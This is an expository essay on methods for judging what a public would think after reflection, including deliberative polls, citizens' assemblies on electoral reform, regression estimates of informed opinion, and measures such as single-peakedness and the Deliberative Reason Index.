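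Polls on energy outside Texas asked about different choices, so they are hard to add to the series. The nearest parallel is from Vermont in 2007, where support for producing the state's electricity mostly or entirely within Vermont fell from 78 to 69 percent, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Energy Choices* (2010). This drop resembles the Texans' greater willingness to buy power from elsewhere, although most Vermonters still preferred to produce their own.

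### The same proposals in four countries

In Meta's 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered the same proposals about how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots resembling people and using past conversations to improve their answers, in both cases as long as users were informed.

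Agreement across four countries is harder to attribute to local politics than agreement across Texas. But majorities in each country may have held these views from the start, in which case deliberation only confirmed them. To test whether deliberation moved opinions the same way in each country, researchers need to compare each country's shift with the change in its control group. The analysis by Goyal and colleagues found that opinions mostly became less spread out, but it combines the countries. The result could therefore mean that the countries' average opinions moved closer together, or that people within each country became more alike while the countries stayed as far apart as before.

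The forum also had one sponsor with a commercial interest in the answers, and one team designed it. Repeating it with an independent team that wrote its own booklet would check *m* better than adding a fifth country.

### Three assemblies on electoral reform

In the mid-2000s, governments in British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario each asked a citizens' assembly to consider how the public should elect its representatives. *When Citizens Decide* (Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, 2011) compares the three. Members spent almost a year learning about electoral systems, consulting the public and debating what to recommend. The assemblies had separate staff and teachers, so they were more independent of one another than the Texas polls were.

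British Columbia and Ontario both used first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. A party can win a large majority of seats this way with much less than a majority of votes. Both assemblies recommended a more proportional system, but they chose different ones:

- British Columbia's assembly recommended the **single transferable vote**. Voters rank the candidates in a district that elects several members. If a voter's favourite has no chance of winning, or has more votes than needed, all or part of the vote passes to the next choice.
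- Ontario's assembly recommended a **mixed member proportional** system. Voters choose a local representative and, separately, a party. Extra seats then bring each party's total closer to its share of the party vote.

The Netherlands already had proportional representation. Its assembly recommended keeping it and giving voters more influence over which of a party's candidates win seats.

All three assemblies therefore favoured a proportional system, though they differed on how to achieve proportionality. In both Canadian provinces, the assemblies voted by large margins to reject first-past-the-post.

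Most members started without a considered opinion. Fournier and colleagues write that they "initially knew basically nothing about electoral systems". The assemblies can show what people came to want after learning about a technical subject, but offer little evidence of how settled opinions change.

### Why the recommendations differed

The Dutch proposal was probably so different because the Dutch already had proportional representation and did not need to ask for it. British Columbia and Ontario both started with first-past-the-post, so their existing electoral systems can't explain why they chose differently from each other.

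Recent elections may have played a part. In 1996 a party in British Columbia won a majority of seats although its main rival had received more votes, and in 2001 the opposition won only two seats. Ontario had experienced nothing so dramatic. But British Columbia's results were a reason to reject the existing system, which both assemblies did, and they don't obviously favour one proportional system over another.

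Fournier and colleagues believe the two Canadian assemblies chose differently because their members valued different objectives. If so, the disagreement would not count against the idea that reflection leads to predictable conclusions. People who care most about choosing between individual candidates might reasonably prefer the single transferable vote, while those who care most about keeping one local representative might prefer the mixed system.

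This explanation works only if members already held those values when they arrived, but there are signs that the assemblies helped to form them. At British Columbia's first meeting, research director Kenneth Carty gave a lecture that contrasted "adversarial" politics under first-past-the-post with more consensual systems. An observer reports in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French 2012) that members of one discussion group already sympathised with a less adversarial model by the end of that first day. The observer later concluded that staff had helped to identify the assembly's "core values" early on. In Ontario, a committee of the legislature had recommended criteria for judging electoral systems before the assembly met, and members based their analysis of the options on these criteria, according to an article in the Canadian Parliamentary Review.

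Members told researchers that they did not feel led by the staff, and Fournier and colleagues found no perceptible bias in how staff presented the options. Fournier and colleagues still find it hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all. Their judgement is not fully independent, since Carty and Jonathan Rose, who led the teaching in Ontario, are two of the book's five authors. Members may also not have noticed the influence of a good teacher who was trying to be fair.

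The wider public had little influence on British Columbia's assembly. Members held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions, and most of those who expressed a view preferred the mixed system, but members chose the single transferable vote. By then they knew far more about electoral systems than most of the people who addressed them, and fewer than a third of members found the hearings very informative. They may have reasoned their way to a different conclusion from the public's, or they may have developed a shared outlook over months with the same colleagues and teachers.

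French doubts that another representative assembly in British Columbia, given the same resources, would also have chosen the single transferable vote. If the 161 members had decided separately, the lopsided vote would suggest that another sample would probably have agreed. But they studied and argued as one body, so their votes are closer to one observation than to 161 independent ones. Nobody convened a second assembly in either province, which would be needed to tell whether the different results reflect a difference between the two publics or only between the two particular groups.

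### Assembly recommendations and public votes

Several governments have put an assembly's recommendation to a referendum, which seems to offer a check on whether the assembly represented the public's views. In British Columbia, 57 percent of voters supported the single transferable vote in 2005, just short of the 60 percent the government required, but support fell to 39 percent in a second referendum in 2009. In Ontario, only 37 percent supported the mixed-member proportional system in 2007.

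Not much should be read into either of British Columbia's two referendums, because support for the same assembly recommendation differed by 18 percentage points between them. The assembly would have seemed to have nearly predicted the public's view if only the first had been held, but badly out of touch if only the second had. French suggests that voters in 2005 may still have had the lopsided elections of 1996 and 2001 in mind.

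Many of the voters who supported the change in 2005 had not thought through the electoral system themselves. French describes research by Cutler and colleagues, who found that one large group of voters relied on knowing that the assembly's members were ordinary people who had deliberated fairly and largely agreed. This is a sensible way to vote on a technical subject, but it means that some of the 57 percent were trusting the assembly's judgement, so their votes are not independent evidence that they would have reached the same conclusion themselves.

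Ireland is the best-known case in which an assembly and the public agreed. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a judge as chair, considered the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. In the final votes, 64 percent of members recommended that abortion be lawful regardless of the reason. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters voted to remove the restrictions from the constitution and let parliament legislate.

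The figures are close, but they come from different questions. Voters could support removing the constitutional restrictions while wanting tighter limits than the assembly had proposed. Public opinion had also been changing for years. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly may have had a large effect by persuading politicians to hold the referendum, but its members probably ended up close to a view that much of the public already held. This kind of agreement doesn't show that deliberation can reveal what people would come to think.

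Abortion and electoral reform also differ in how much voters knew. Most Irish voters had long been familiar with the arguments about abortion, while many Canadians had probably never heard of the system they were asked to adopt. A public that has had years to consider an issue is more likely to agree with an assembly, whether or not the assembly deliberated well.

Disagreement between an assembly and a referendum is also a poor test of Fishkin's claim, which is about what the public would think under good conditions. Most voters in a referendum have not spent months studying the question, so an assembly could be right about their informed views even if its recommendation loses. A referendum tests whether a recommendation can win support in an ordinary campaign, with its slogans and party loyalties.

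Fournier and colleagues tried to address this problem with a simulation. In their surveys, the few voters who knew about the assembly and electoral reform were more favourable to the recommendations. They estimated that support would have been much higher if all voters had been as well informed and had voted as this minority did. French objects that the cause could run the other way, since people already unhappy with the electoral system had more reason to learn about a proposal to replace it. If so, giving everyone else the same information might have changed few votes.

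## Statistical estimates of what an informed public would think

Fournier and colleagues' estimate of how better-informed voters would have decided on electoral reform is a type of calculation that political scientists developed in the 1990s. Researchers use an ordinary survey, with no need for a booklet, panel or weekend event. Some people in the survey know a lot about politics and others very little, and researchers estimate what the whole public would think if everyone knew as much as the best-informed people. The result is an **imputed informed opinion**.

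The method is a useful check on deliberative polls because it is prone to different errors. For example, a slanted briefing booklet can't bias the estimates, because the survey respondents never read it. But the method relies on the large assumption that people who know little would, if they learned more, come to think like well-informed people who resemble them in other ways.

### How the calculation works

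The survey has to collect three things: people's opinions, their personal characteristics (such as income, sex and race), and their scores on a test of political knowledge. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives typical test questions, such as how many senators each state has. Researchers then fit an equation to the answers. With one personal characteristic, it is

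*y* = *a* + *b* × *k* + *c* × *x* + *d* × *k* × *x* + *e*

Here *y* is 1 if the person supports a policy and 0 if not, *k* is their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, *x* is the characteristic, and *e* is everything the equation leaves out. The term with *d*, called an interaction, lets knowledge make a bigger difference for some people than for others. Real studies use many characteristics, each with its own interaction.

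The next step is to keep each person's characteristics as they are, set *k* to 1, and average the predictions over all *n* people:

imputed informed opinion = sum of (*a* + *b* + *c* × *x* + *d* × *x*) ÷ *n*

For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually use a version of the equation that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, but the steps are the same.

Suppose a public consists of two groups of equal size:

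| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are less informed | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Support among the less informed | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Support among the informed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Actual support | 37.5% | 57.5% | 47.5% |
| Imputed informed support | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If *x* is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, the equation that fits these figures has *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1, *c* = −0.2 and *d* = 0.2. The predicted support of an informed member of group A is then 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The policy goes from narrow defeat to a comfortable majority. Most of the shift comes from group A, which has more uninformed people and a wider gap in support between informed and uninformed members.

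In this example, a pollster could have found the same 60 percent by asking only informed people, but only because informed people in both groups support the policy at the same rate. If just 40 percent of informed people in group A supported it, a poll of informed people would find 55 percent support, since three-quarters of them belong to group B. The calculation would give 50 percent, because it weights each group by its share of the population.

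Interactions between knowledge and party or ideology can change the conclusion. In 2005 the political scientist Larry Bartels argued that the strong support for George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut was due to "simple ignorance", because better-informed people were more likely to oppose it. But among conservatives and Republicans in the same survey, better-informed people were more likely to support the cut. An equation that gave knowledge the same effect on everyone would have wrongly predicted lower support among better-informed Republicans.

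But including party in the equation assumes that people would keep their party however much they learned, and some might not. If researchers leave it out, they may mistake a difference between the parties for an effect of knowledge. Neither choice is obviously right, so two careful researchers can get different imputed opinions from the same survey.

### Elections, policies and specific facts

Bartels had used the method earlier, in *Uninformed votes* (1996), to test two reasons why voters' ignorance might not affect election results. Voters who know little might follow cues, such as a party label or an endorsement, and vote as they would if they knew more, or their individual mistakes might cancel out in a large electorate. He estimated how voters in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 would have voted if fully informed, using the relationship between information and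 voting among people with similar social and demographic characteristics.

The results contradicted both ideas. On average, a voter's actual probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed version of the same voter. For example, someone with a 60 percent chance of voting Republican might have had a 70 percent chance if fully informed. Most of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Bartels later described this result in *How smart is the American voter?* as putting actual choices about halfway between fully informed voting and tossing a coin.

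Five points would decide many elections, but "fully informed" overstates what Bartels measured. He used interviewers' ratings of how much each person seemed to know about politics. Interviewers may partly have been rating confidence or fluency, and a person with the top rating could still have been wrong about a lot.

Scott Althaus extended the approach from votes to policies in 1998, using questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He found that surveys can make the public look more progressive than an informed public would be on some issues and more conservative on others. The distortion comes partly from the public's low average knowledge and partly from differences in knowledge between social groups, as in groups A and B above. In his later work, informed opinion was generally more liberal on social questions such as abortion and more sceptical of government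 intervention in the economy. These results don't simply favour one political side, although together they look rather like the outlook of educated professionals.

In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) doubted that general knowledge was the right thing to measure. A person can name several Supreme Court justices and still believe that foreign aid takes up much of the federal budget. Gilens combined ordinary survey analysis with a randomized experiment in which some respondents heard a specific fact before giving their opinions. One fact was that the crime rate had been falling for years, and another was that foreign aid accounted for less than one cent of every dollar the government spent.

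People who heard about the crime rate were less supportive of increasing spending on prisons, and those who heard about the aid budget were less supportive of cutting aid. The effects were largest among people with the most general political knowledge, who seemed better able to connect a new fact to a policy.

Setting *k* to 1 in the estimates by Bartels and Althaus gives everyone the opinions of people who do well on a test of general political knowledge, but Gilens's results suggest that many of those people lack facts that would change their minds. If so, the imputed opinion is only a partial correction. It can also get the direction of the change wrong if the facts those people lack all favour the same side.

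### Calculation and deliberation on the same people

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the regression method of Bartels, Althaus and others with Fishkin's deliberative poll on a single sample of respondents. Any difference between the estimates therefore can't be due to sampling different people, a common reason for studies to disagree.

The two methods gave broadly similar results. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences across a range of prominent policy areas, but that these effects mostly cancelled out, leaving modest changes in collective opinion on most issues and substantial ones on a significant minority. Sturgis concluded that this similarity gives some support to both methods.

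That is a reasonable conclusion, because the methods have different weaknesses. The organisers' choice of facts and speakers could have skewed the deliberative poll, but it had no influence on the regression. The regression could have been skewed because informed people are unusual, whereas a deliberative poll also records how less-informed people change. If both methods show a shift in the same direction, it is less likely that either the booklet or the peculiarities of informed people produced all of it. The regression is therefore a little like a repeat of the poll by an independent team with its own materials, which none of the Texas polls had.

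But the two methods may share a bias. The people who write briefing booklets and sit on panels are well informed and highly educated. If they share an outlook with the survey's best-informed respondents, participants could move toward it during the weekend, and the regression would predict the same movement. The methods would then agree because the outlook of one social class influenced both.

How impressive the agreement is also depends on whether one compares levels of support or shifts in support. Suppose 50 percent of the sample support a policy before deliberation, the calculation gives 53 percent and the deliberative poll ends at 47. The two estimates are only six points apart and might reasonably count as similar, but the first implies that information raises support and the second that it lowers it. When most shifts are modest, two methods will tend to produce similar levels of support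 whether or not the shifts match. The minority of issues with large shifts is therefore the best test of whether the methods agree.

The two methods will probably disagree somewhat even if both work. The regression predicts opinion at the top of the knowledge scale, but most participants don't reach that level in a weekend. The regression also usually measures general political knowledge, while participants learn mainly about the topic of the event. Participants also learn from meeting people whose lives differ from their own, which tests of political knowledge don't measure.

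### A referendum on an Australian republic

An Australian case shows how much the choice between general and specific knowledge can matter. In November 1999 Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and her governor-general with a president chosen by parliament. In *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues describe a deliberative poll that brought 347 people to Canberra two weeks before the vote. They present the poll as an unusually direct test of whether people would vote differently if they knew more.

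Support for the proposal rose from 57 to 73 percent over the weekend. In the referendum itself, 55 percent of voters rejected it. Most of the movement came from people who wanted a republic but had first preferred to elect the president themselves:

| First choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| President chosen by parliament (the proposal) | 21% | 64% |
| President elected by the public | 51.5% | 20.5% |
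| Keep the existing system | 27.5% | 15.7% |

Many participants seem to have decided that a direct election would turn a ceremonial office into a political one. The share who wanted a president from outside politics rose from 53 to 88 percent. Factual beliefs also changed, with the share who thought that a republic would have to change the Australian flag falling from 59 percent before the event to 8 percent afterwards.

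On five questions about the existing system and the proposal, the average share of correct answers rose from 39 to 70 percent. Random guessing would have produced 27 percent, so participants started with very little of the relevant knowledge. On four questions about politics in general, such as which party was closer to business, the average rose only 6 points. The shift in opinion seems to have depended on details of the proposal, which even people who followed politics had little reason to know. An estimate based on general knowledge could easily have missed that shift.

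The 16-point rise is a raw change, not adjusted for any shift in opinion among people who stayed at home during a noisy campaign. Participants' revised beliefs also mostly favoured the Yes side. Some revisions corrected plain mistakes, like the one about the flag. Others concerned contestable predictions, such as whether a president would be more likely to clash with the prime minister (the share who thought so fell from 44 to 23 percent). A knowledge test can be used to check whether participants learned the facts, but not whether their predictions were right.

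### Whether others would come to agree with the informed

The main objection to imputed opinion is that people who know a lot about politics differ from others in ways that surveys don't measure. They may be more curious, trust institutions more, or have friends who argue about politics. Any of these could affect both their knowledge and their preferences. People can also learn about an issue because they already have a view on it, as French argued about electoral reform.

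In the two-group example, suppose knowledge accounts for only half of the gap in support between informed and less-informed people, and temperament for the rest. Informing everyone would then raise support among the less informed from 30 to 45 percent in group A and from 50 to 55 percent in group B. Overall support would be 53.75 percent instead of the imputed 60.

If a deliberative poll ended at 53.75 percent, there could be two explanations. Knowledge might explain only part of the gap, in which case support would never reach 60 percent. Or knowledge might explain the whole gap but the weekend fully informed only half of the people who needed it, in which case more time would raise support to 60 percent. The final average can't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't show where opinion would settle after long reflection.

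One reply is that the equation already adjusts for characteristics such as income and education, but election surveys rarely measure curiosity or temperament. Gilens's experiment is a better reply because he randomly chose who heard each fact, so hidden differences between people can't explain the result. It shows that ignorance of particular facts affects opinions, but not that the imputed figures are the right size, since hearing one fact chosen by a researcher is very different from becoming well informed.

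A third reply is to use deliberative polls, which inform the same people whose opinions the calculation is meant to predict. In his doctoral thesis, *Political attitudes*, Sturgis (2002) used deliberative-poll data alongside regression to get closer to identifying cause and effect. He concluded that uneven political awareness causes systematic differences in people's beliefs and probably makes it harder for some groups to pursue their interests. But a deliberative poll provides more than information, so knowledge may not be what changes participants' opinions.

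Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, examined a three-day deliberative poll held before the European Parliament elections of June 2009. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change. Sanders tested five possible mechanisms, and gains in knowledge did not satisfactorily explain these changes. If something else caused them, a regression on knowledge could match the result of a deliberative poll but give the wrong reason for it.

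His result is not decisive, because knowledge gains are hard to measure with a short quiz, and participants' knowledge at the end of the British crime poll did predict most of the shifts in opinion. Still, the two polls together leave the link between learning and opinion change less certain than the calculation requires.

Even if less-informed people would come to agree with informed people, informed opinion can itself change. In *Do we live in a 'Post-Truth' era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2021) applied the method to American election surveys from 2004 to 2016 and found that the gap between actual and imputed opinion had shrunk on immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples. He takes this as evidence that facts have come to matter less to political opinion. But the gap would also shrink if the public had learned more, or if well-informed people had sorted themselves into opposing camps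 whose differences cancelled out. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the public already holds the views it would hold on reflection.

Unlike the views participants report after a deliberative poll, an imputed opinion belongs to no particular person, and the less-informed members of a group get no chance to reject it. Language models' forecasts of opinion change have the same limitation. Althaus (2010), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, places imputation in a much older dispute about how to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Marx and Burke thought an observer could identify a group's interests without asking its members. Imputation is less presumptuous, since it starts from what similar people say they want, but it still uses some people's views to represent those of others.

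## Whether opinions after deliberation are more reflective

A shift in opinion doesn't by itself show that people have reflected more carefully. Luskin and colleagues describe the ideal as "full-consideration" attitudes, the attitudes people would hold if they had unlimited information and reflected on it without limit. Because nobody can observe those attitudes, researchers have looked for signs of reflection in people's answers, such as whether their policy preferences are consistent with one another or match their beliefs and values.

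This approach doesn't require researchers to decide which policy is right, but people can form an orderly set of opinions without reflecting, for example by copying a political party's positions.

### Ranking options along a shared line

Single-peakedness may be a sign of reflection. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed along a shared line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In the New Haven poll, preferences on tax sharing came closer to this pattern.

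Suppose three voters are choosing how to generate electricity. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest option, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and gas is in between.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| Bob | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Cal | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Ann and Cal prefer coal to gas, Ann and Bob prefer gas to wind, and Bob and Cal prefer wind to coal. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. This happens because Cal ranks coal and wind, the two ends of the line, above gas, the middle. If Cal came to see gas as a compromise and ranked it second, gas would beat both coal and wind, even though the three voters would still have different favourites.

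*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation has this effect, using rankings on thirteen issues from nine deliberative polls. As in the New Haven study, the measure was the largest share of participants whose rankings all fitted one line. This share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points.

They also divided the issues by how much public attention each had received, and divided participants by how well they did on a knowledge test after the event. These are the average changes in the share:

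| Public attention | All participants | Less informed | Better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (seven issues) | +0.141 | +0.133 | +0.209 |
| Moderate (three issues) | +0.116 | +0.103 | +0.130 |
| High (three issues) | −0.006 | −0.106 | +0.081 |

The figures by knowledge leave out three of the low-attention issues, because those polls asked too few factual questions.

Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so participants weren't simply coming to agree on a policy. List and colleagues conclude that people came to agree on what they were disagreeing about.

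The larger gains among better-informed participants suggest that learning played a part. List and colleagues also see them as evidence against the explanation that participants copied rankings from politicians they liked. But someone who learns a lot about an issue may also learn which political camp holds which position, so the knowledge test doesn't fully separate understanding from copying.

Some of the increase may also have come from people giving more careful answers. With four options, about a third of random rankings will fit any given line. If participants answered the first survey carelessly and the second attentively, the share would rise even if the opinions they had formed weren't particularly thoughtful. Most of these comparisons had no control group, although the New Haven experiment suggests that the sessions caused most of the increase there.

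The share of participants whose rankings fit a single line can also fall when people are learning. In the Australian poll on becoming a republic, it fell from 0.828 to 0.776. Before the event, the best-fitting line ran from a president chosen by parliament, through a president elected by the public, to the Queen. Afterwards, the president chosen by parliament was in the middle, which is consistent with other evidence that many participants had come to see direct election as the more radical change. The better-informed participants fitted the new line better than they had fitted the old one. Among the less informed, the share fell from 0.860 to 0.682, partly because many still ranked the options along the old line.

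An Australian whose main concern was the power of politicians could coherently want to elect the president but prefer the Queen to a president chosen by politicians, and that ranking would not fit the new line. Cal could also have a good reason, such as a belief that new gas plants would delay wind power for decades while the old coal plants will soon close anyway. Single-peakedness shows that people are thinking about the choice in the same terms, but those may not be the best terms.

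### Consistency across issues

Attitude constraint is the extent to which a person's position on one issue predicts their position on another. Constraint is high if, for example, most people who favour higher taxes on the rich also favour more generous unemployment benefits. Converse found low constraint in the American public, which he took as evidence that many people had no real system of political beliefs.

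Deliberation might increase constraint by helping people notice that the same reason applies to several policies. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, cites Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Nick Allum (2005) as evidence that people who take part in deliberative forums develop more constrained attitudes. Sturgis and his colleagues compared the correlations between participants' answers before and after five British deliberative polls from the 1990s. As with other results from whole events, the increase could have come from the information, the discussion or something else.

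Blumenau tested one part of deliberation, giving reasons, in a survey of more than 4,000 people in the UK. Each person answered questions on four of six issues, which included the minimum wage, transgender rights and offensive speech. Half first wrote down as many reasons as they could for their view, and the other half only chose a position. If reflection makes opinions more coherent, those who wrote down reasons should have given more consistent answers.

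Giving reasons mostly did not make people's opinions more consistent or more stable. Constraint, meaning how well a person's opinions on different issues fit together, was marginally higher among those who gave reasons in one sample, but not in a second. When Blumenau questioned the first sample again four or five months later, those who had given reasons had kept to their earlier answers no more closely than the others. In an earlier American experiment by John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, stopping to think increased constraint only among politically sophisticated people, but the experiment had just 450 respondents.

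These results are evidence against the idea that people already have coherent opinions, which they can express once they stop and think. They are weaker evidence about deliberation, because respondents only explained their own views, without receiving new information or being challenged. Blumenau concludes that any effect of deliberation on the quality of opinions must come from something other than giving reasons privately.

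It's also unclear whether higher constraint is a good sign, since the easiest way to have consistent opinions is to adopt a party's whole programme. In America in One Room, Republicans became more sympathetic to refugees, and Democrats became less supportive of a $15 minimum wage. When parties converge like this, a person's view on refugees predicts their view on wages less well, so constraint tends to fall. Yet these shifts are among those that look most like people responding to arguments instead of following their party.

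A narrower test is whether people's beliefs about a single issue become more developed. Smets and Isernia compared participants with a control group in the 2009 Europe-wide poll that Sanders studied. Participants' beliefs became more complex and nuanced on some issues, but not on immigration. Sanders had found that participants became more liberal on immigration, so their opinions moved without any sign that their beliefs had become more developed.

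### The Deliberative Reason Index

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), a measure that connects policies to the beliefs and values behind them. The idea is that two people should agree about what to do to the same degree that they agree about the relevant considerations.

Participants first arrange 20 to 40 statements about the issue from the one they most agree with to the one they most disagree with. The statements for the Queensland jury on the Bloomfield Track included claims that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs and that the road's most important use was tourism. Participants then rank a small number of policies. The jurors had five options, ranging from closing the road to upgrading it with bitumen.

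The researchers then take every possible pair of participants and calculate two correlations:

- *c* is how similar their answers on the considerations are.
- *p* is how similar their policy rankings are.

Both run from −1 (opposite answers) through 0 (unrelated answers) to 1 (identical answers). On a graph with *c* on one axis and *p* on the other, a perfectly consistent pair lies on the diagonal line where *c* = *p*. The pair's inconsistency is its shortest distance from that line:

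*d* = |*c* − *p*| ÷ √2

The index for the group is based on the average distance. Since *d* is always the gap between the two correlations divided by √2, the gap itself can be used instead, with a change of scale. In a simple form, this gives

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |*c* − *p*|

The score is 1 if every pair is perfectly consistent and falls as the gaps grow. Suppose a group has three members, Dana, Eli and Fay, who form three pairs:

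| Pair | *c* and *p* before | Gap before | *c* and *p* after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and Eli | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dana and Fay | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Eli and Fay | 0.2 and −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.25 and −0.4 | 0.15 |

The average gap is 0.3 before deliberation and 0.15 after it, so the index rises from 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Dana and Eli now agree more about policy, which is consistent with their agreement about the considerations. Eli and Fay have discovered that they disagree about the considerations, and their policy rankings have moved further apart. The index doesn't measure consensus, since it rose even though average agreement on policy across the three pairs fell slightly, from 0.07 to 0.

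In the Queensland jury, which had twelve jurors and therefore 66 possible pairs, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberation, many jurors agreed about the considerations but ranked the policies very differently. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the interest groups' claims that had dominated public debate about the road.

### Nineteen forums

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues analysed and fell in three, with the largest rise in the Queensland jury. The median change was a rise of 0.13. Eleven of the rises were statistically significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test for an increase.

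The index rose in each of three Australian forums on energy, which is some evidence that the gains are repeatable. It went from 0.25 to 0.48 in Western Australia, from 0.24 to 0.47 in New South Wales and from 0.28 to 0.62 in Victoria. The three groups didn't necessarily reach the same view on energy, since groups with opposite policy preferences could have the same index.

Only two of the studies had control groups. In a Swedish study, Uppsala Speaks, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, while it fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in the control group. In an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, it rose from 0.34 to 0.47, compared with a rise from 0.43 to 0.45 among the controls. Both comparisons favour deliberation, but the Swedish control group had only 20 people, and its index fell by 0.12 without any deliberation. A typical gain of 0.13 in one small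 forum is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the consistency across forums is more persuasive.

The analysis also covers only 387 of the 722 people who took part in the 19 forums, and only 41 of the 165 in a forum about a bridge in Fremantle. If people who found the event confusing were less likely to complete both surveys, the gains would look larger than they were.

Niemeyer and colleagues found that the strongest influence on the index was group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate together. They graded it from level 1, with hardly any introductions, to level 5. At level 3, organisers explain the norms of good discussion. At level 4, participants work out their own rules, and level 5 adds training in mindfulness. The average changes in their forums were:

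| Group building | Number of forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Level 3 | 4 | +0.13 |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 11 | +0.20 |

The forums also differed in their topics, members and organisers, so group building may not explain the whole difference. The two groups in the Swedish study are easier to compare because they considered the same topic. The index rose by 0.19 in the group that received a briefing and by 0.24 in the group at level 5. This 0.05 gap is slightly smaller than the 0.07 gap between level 3 and the higher levels in the table, and some of the Swedish gap could be due to the mindfulness training.

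Group building seemed to help most on complex issues, where participants otherwise found it harder to connect considerations to policies. Giving participants direct influence on government decisions did not reliably help, and on the most complex issues it was associated with lower scores, perhaps because people who expect their recommendation to take effect have more reason to bargain. Education, age and gender made little difference.

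Longer events did not produce higher scores either, which is some evidence against the idea that people's views become more reflective the longer they think. However, these forums all lasted between one and four days, so they can't show what would happen over months. The organisers may also have given more time to harder questions.

### What a high index can hide

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that social pressure can't easily explain their results. If people only copied the group's preferred policy, their preferences would become more alike while their considerations stayed different, and the index would fall. If they conformed on both preferences and considerations, the index could rise, but the gains should then come from pairs who had reached agreement. But the researchers found that pairs who still disagreed on both had also become more consistent.

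This is a good reply to the charge of simple conformity, but people can also match their considerations to their policies without reflecting. In a public divided into two hostile parties, each party might tell its supporters both what to believe and what to want. Two members of the same party might then have *c* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.9, and two members of opposing parties *c* = −0.8 and *p* = −0.8. Every gap between *c* and *p* would be zero, so the index would be 1, even if nobody had ever considered the other side's case.

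The index also can't show whether considerations determine preferences or the other way round. Blumenau describes a school of psychologists who think people usually adopt a position by intuition and find reasons for it afterwards. Someone who arrived wanting to close the Bloomfield Track, and left with more environmental reasons for closing it, would become more consistent without questioning the policy.

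A pair also counts as perfectly consistent when both correlations are 0, because the gap between them is 0, even though the pair's answers show no common reasoning. Giving less weight to pairs whose correlations are both weak could reduce this problem.

The index also doesn't depend on whether the considerations are true. Niemeyer and colleagues intend this, because they want a measure that doesn't judge the substance of people's conclusions. They expect groups that take all the relevant considerations into account to reject indefensible beliefs such as conspiracy theories. That may often happen, but a group that shares a false belief and consistently bases its policy preferences on it will still score well. The researchers also choose the statements participants rate, so a consideration they leave out can't affect the score.

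A group's index can improve because people leave. Niemeyer and colleagues report that in one forum on climate change, some of the most committed sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers were present, and left the event once they realised their views would not prevail. The index then rose. However well or badly the sceptics had reasoned, the remaining group was a less representative sample of the public.

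A knowledge test can fill some of these gaps by detecting false beliefs that the index ignores. Single-peakedness, constraint and the DRI are less useful as checks on one another, because a public that closely follows its party leaders could score well on all three. The evidence is most convincing when people learn, become more consistent and also give up some of their own side's positions.

### Whether there is one informed standpoint

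All these measures rest on the assumption that deliberation moves people toward the views they would hold if fully informed. Some philosophers doubt that there is any single set of such views. They mainly object to the theory that the best life for you is the one a fully informed version of you would choose, but the same objections apply to claims about what a public would want on reflection.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how anyone could become informed enough to compare all the lives open to them. Some things have to be experienced to be understood, so descriptions aren't enough. But no one can have every relevant experience while already knowing about all the others. Part of what it's like to live in an Amish community, for example, may be not knowing the alternatives. Someone who tried it after years in a city would not have the same experience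 as a person who grew up in the community.

One solution would be to wipe the person's memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this would produce a reliable judge, because the person would suddenly have to weigh many lives, each remembered from the point of view of someone with different values. There is no obvious reason to trust that person's verdict, or to think it would be the same if the memories returned in a different way.

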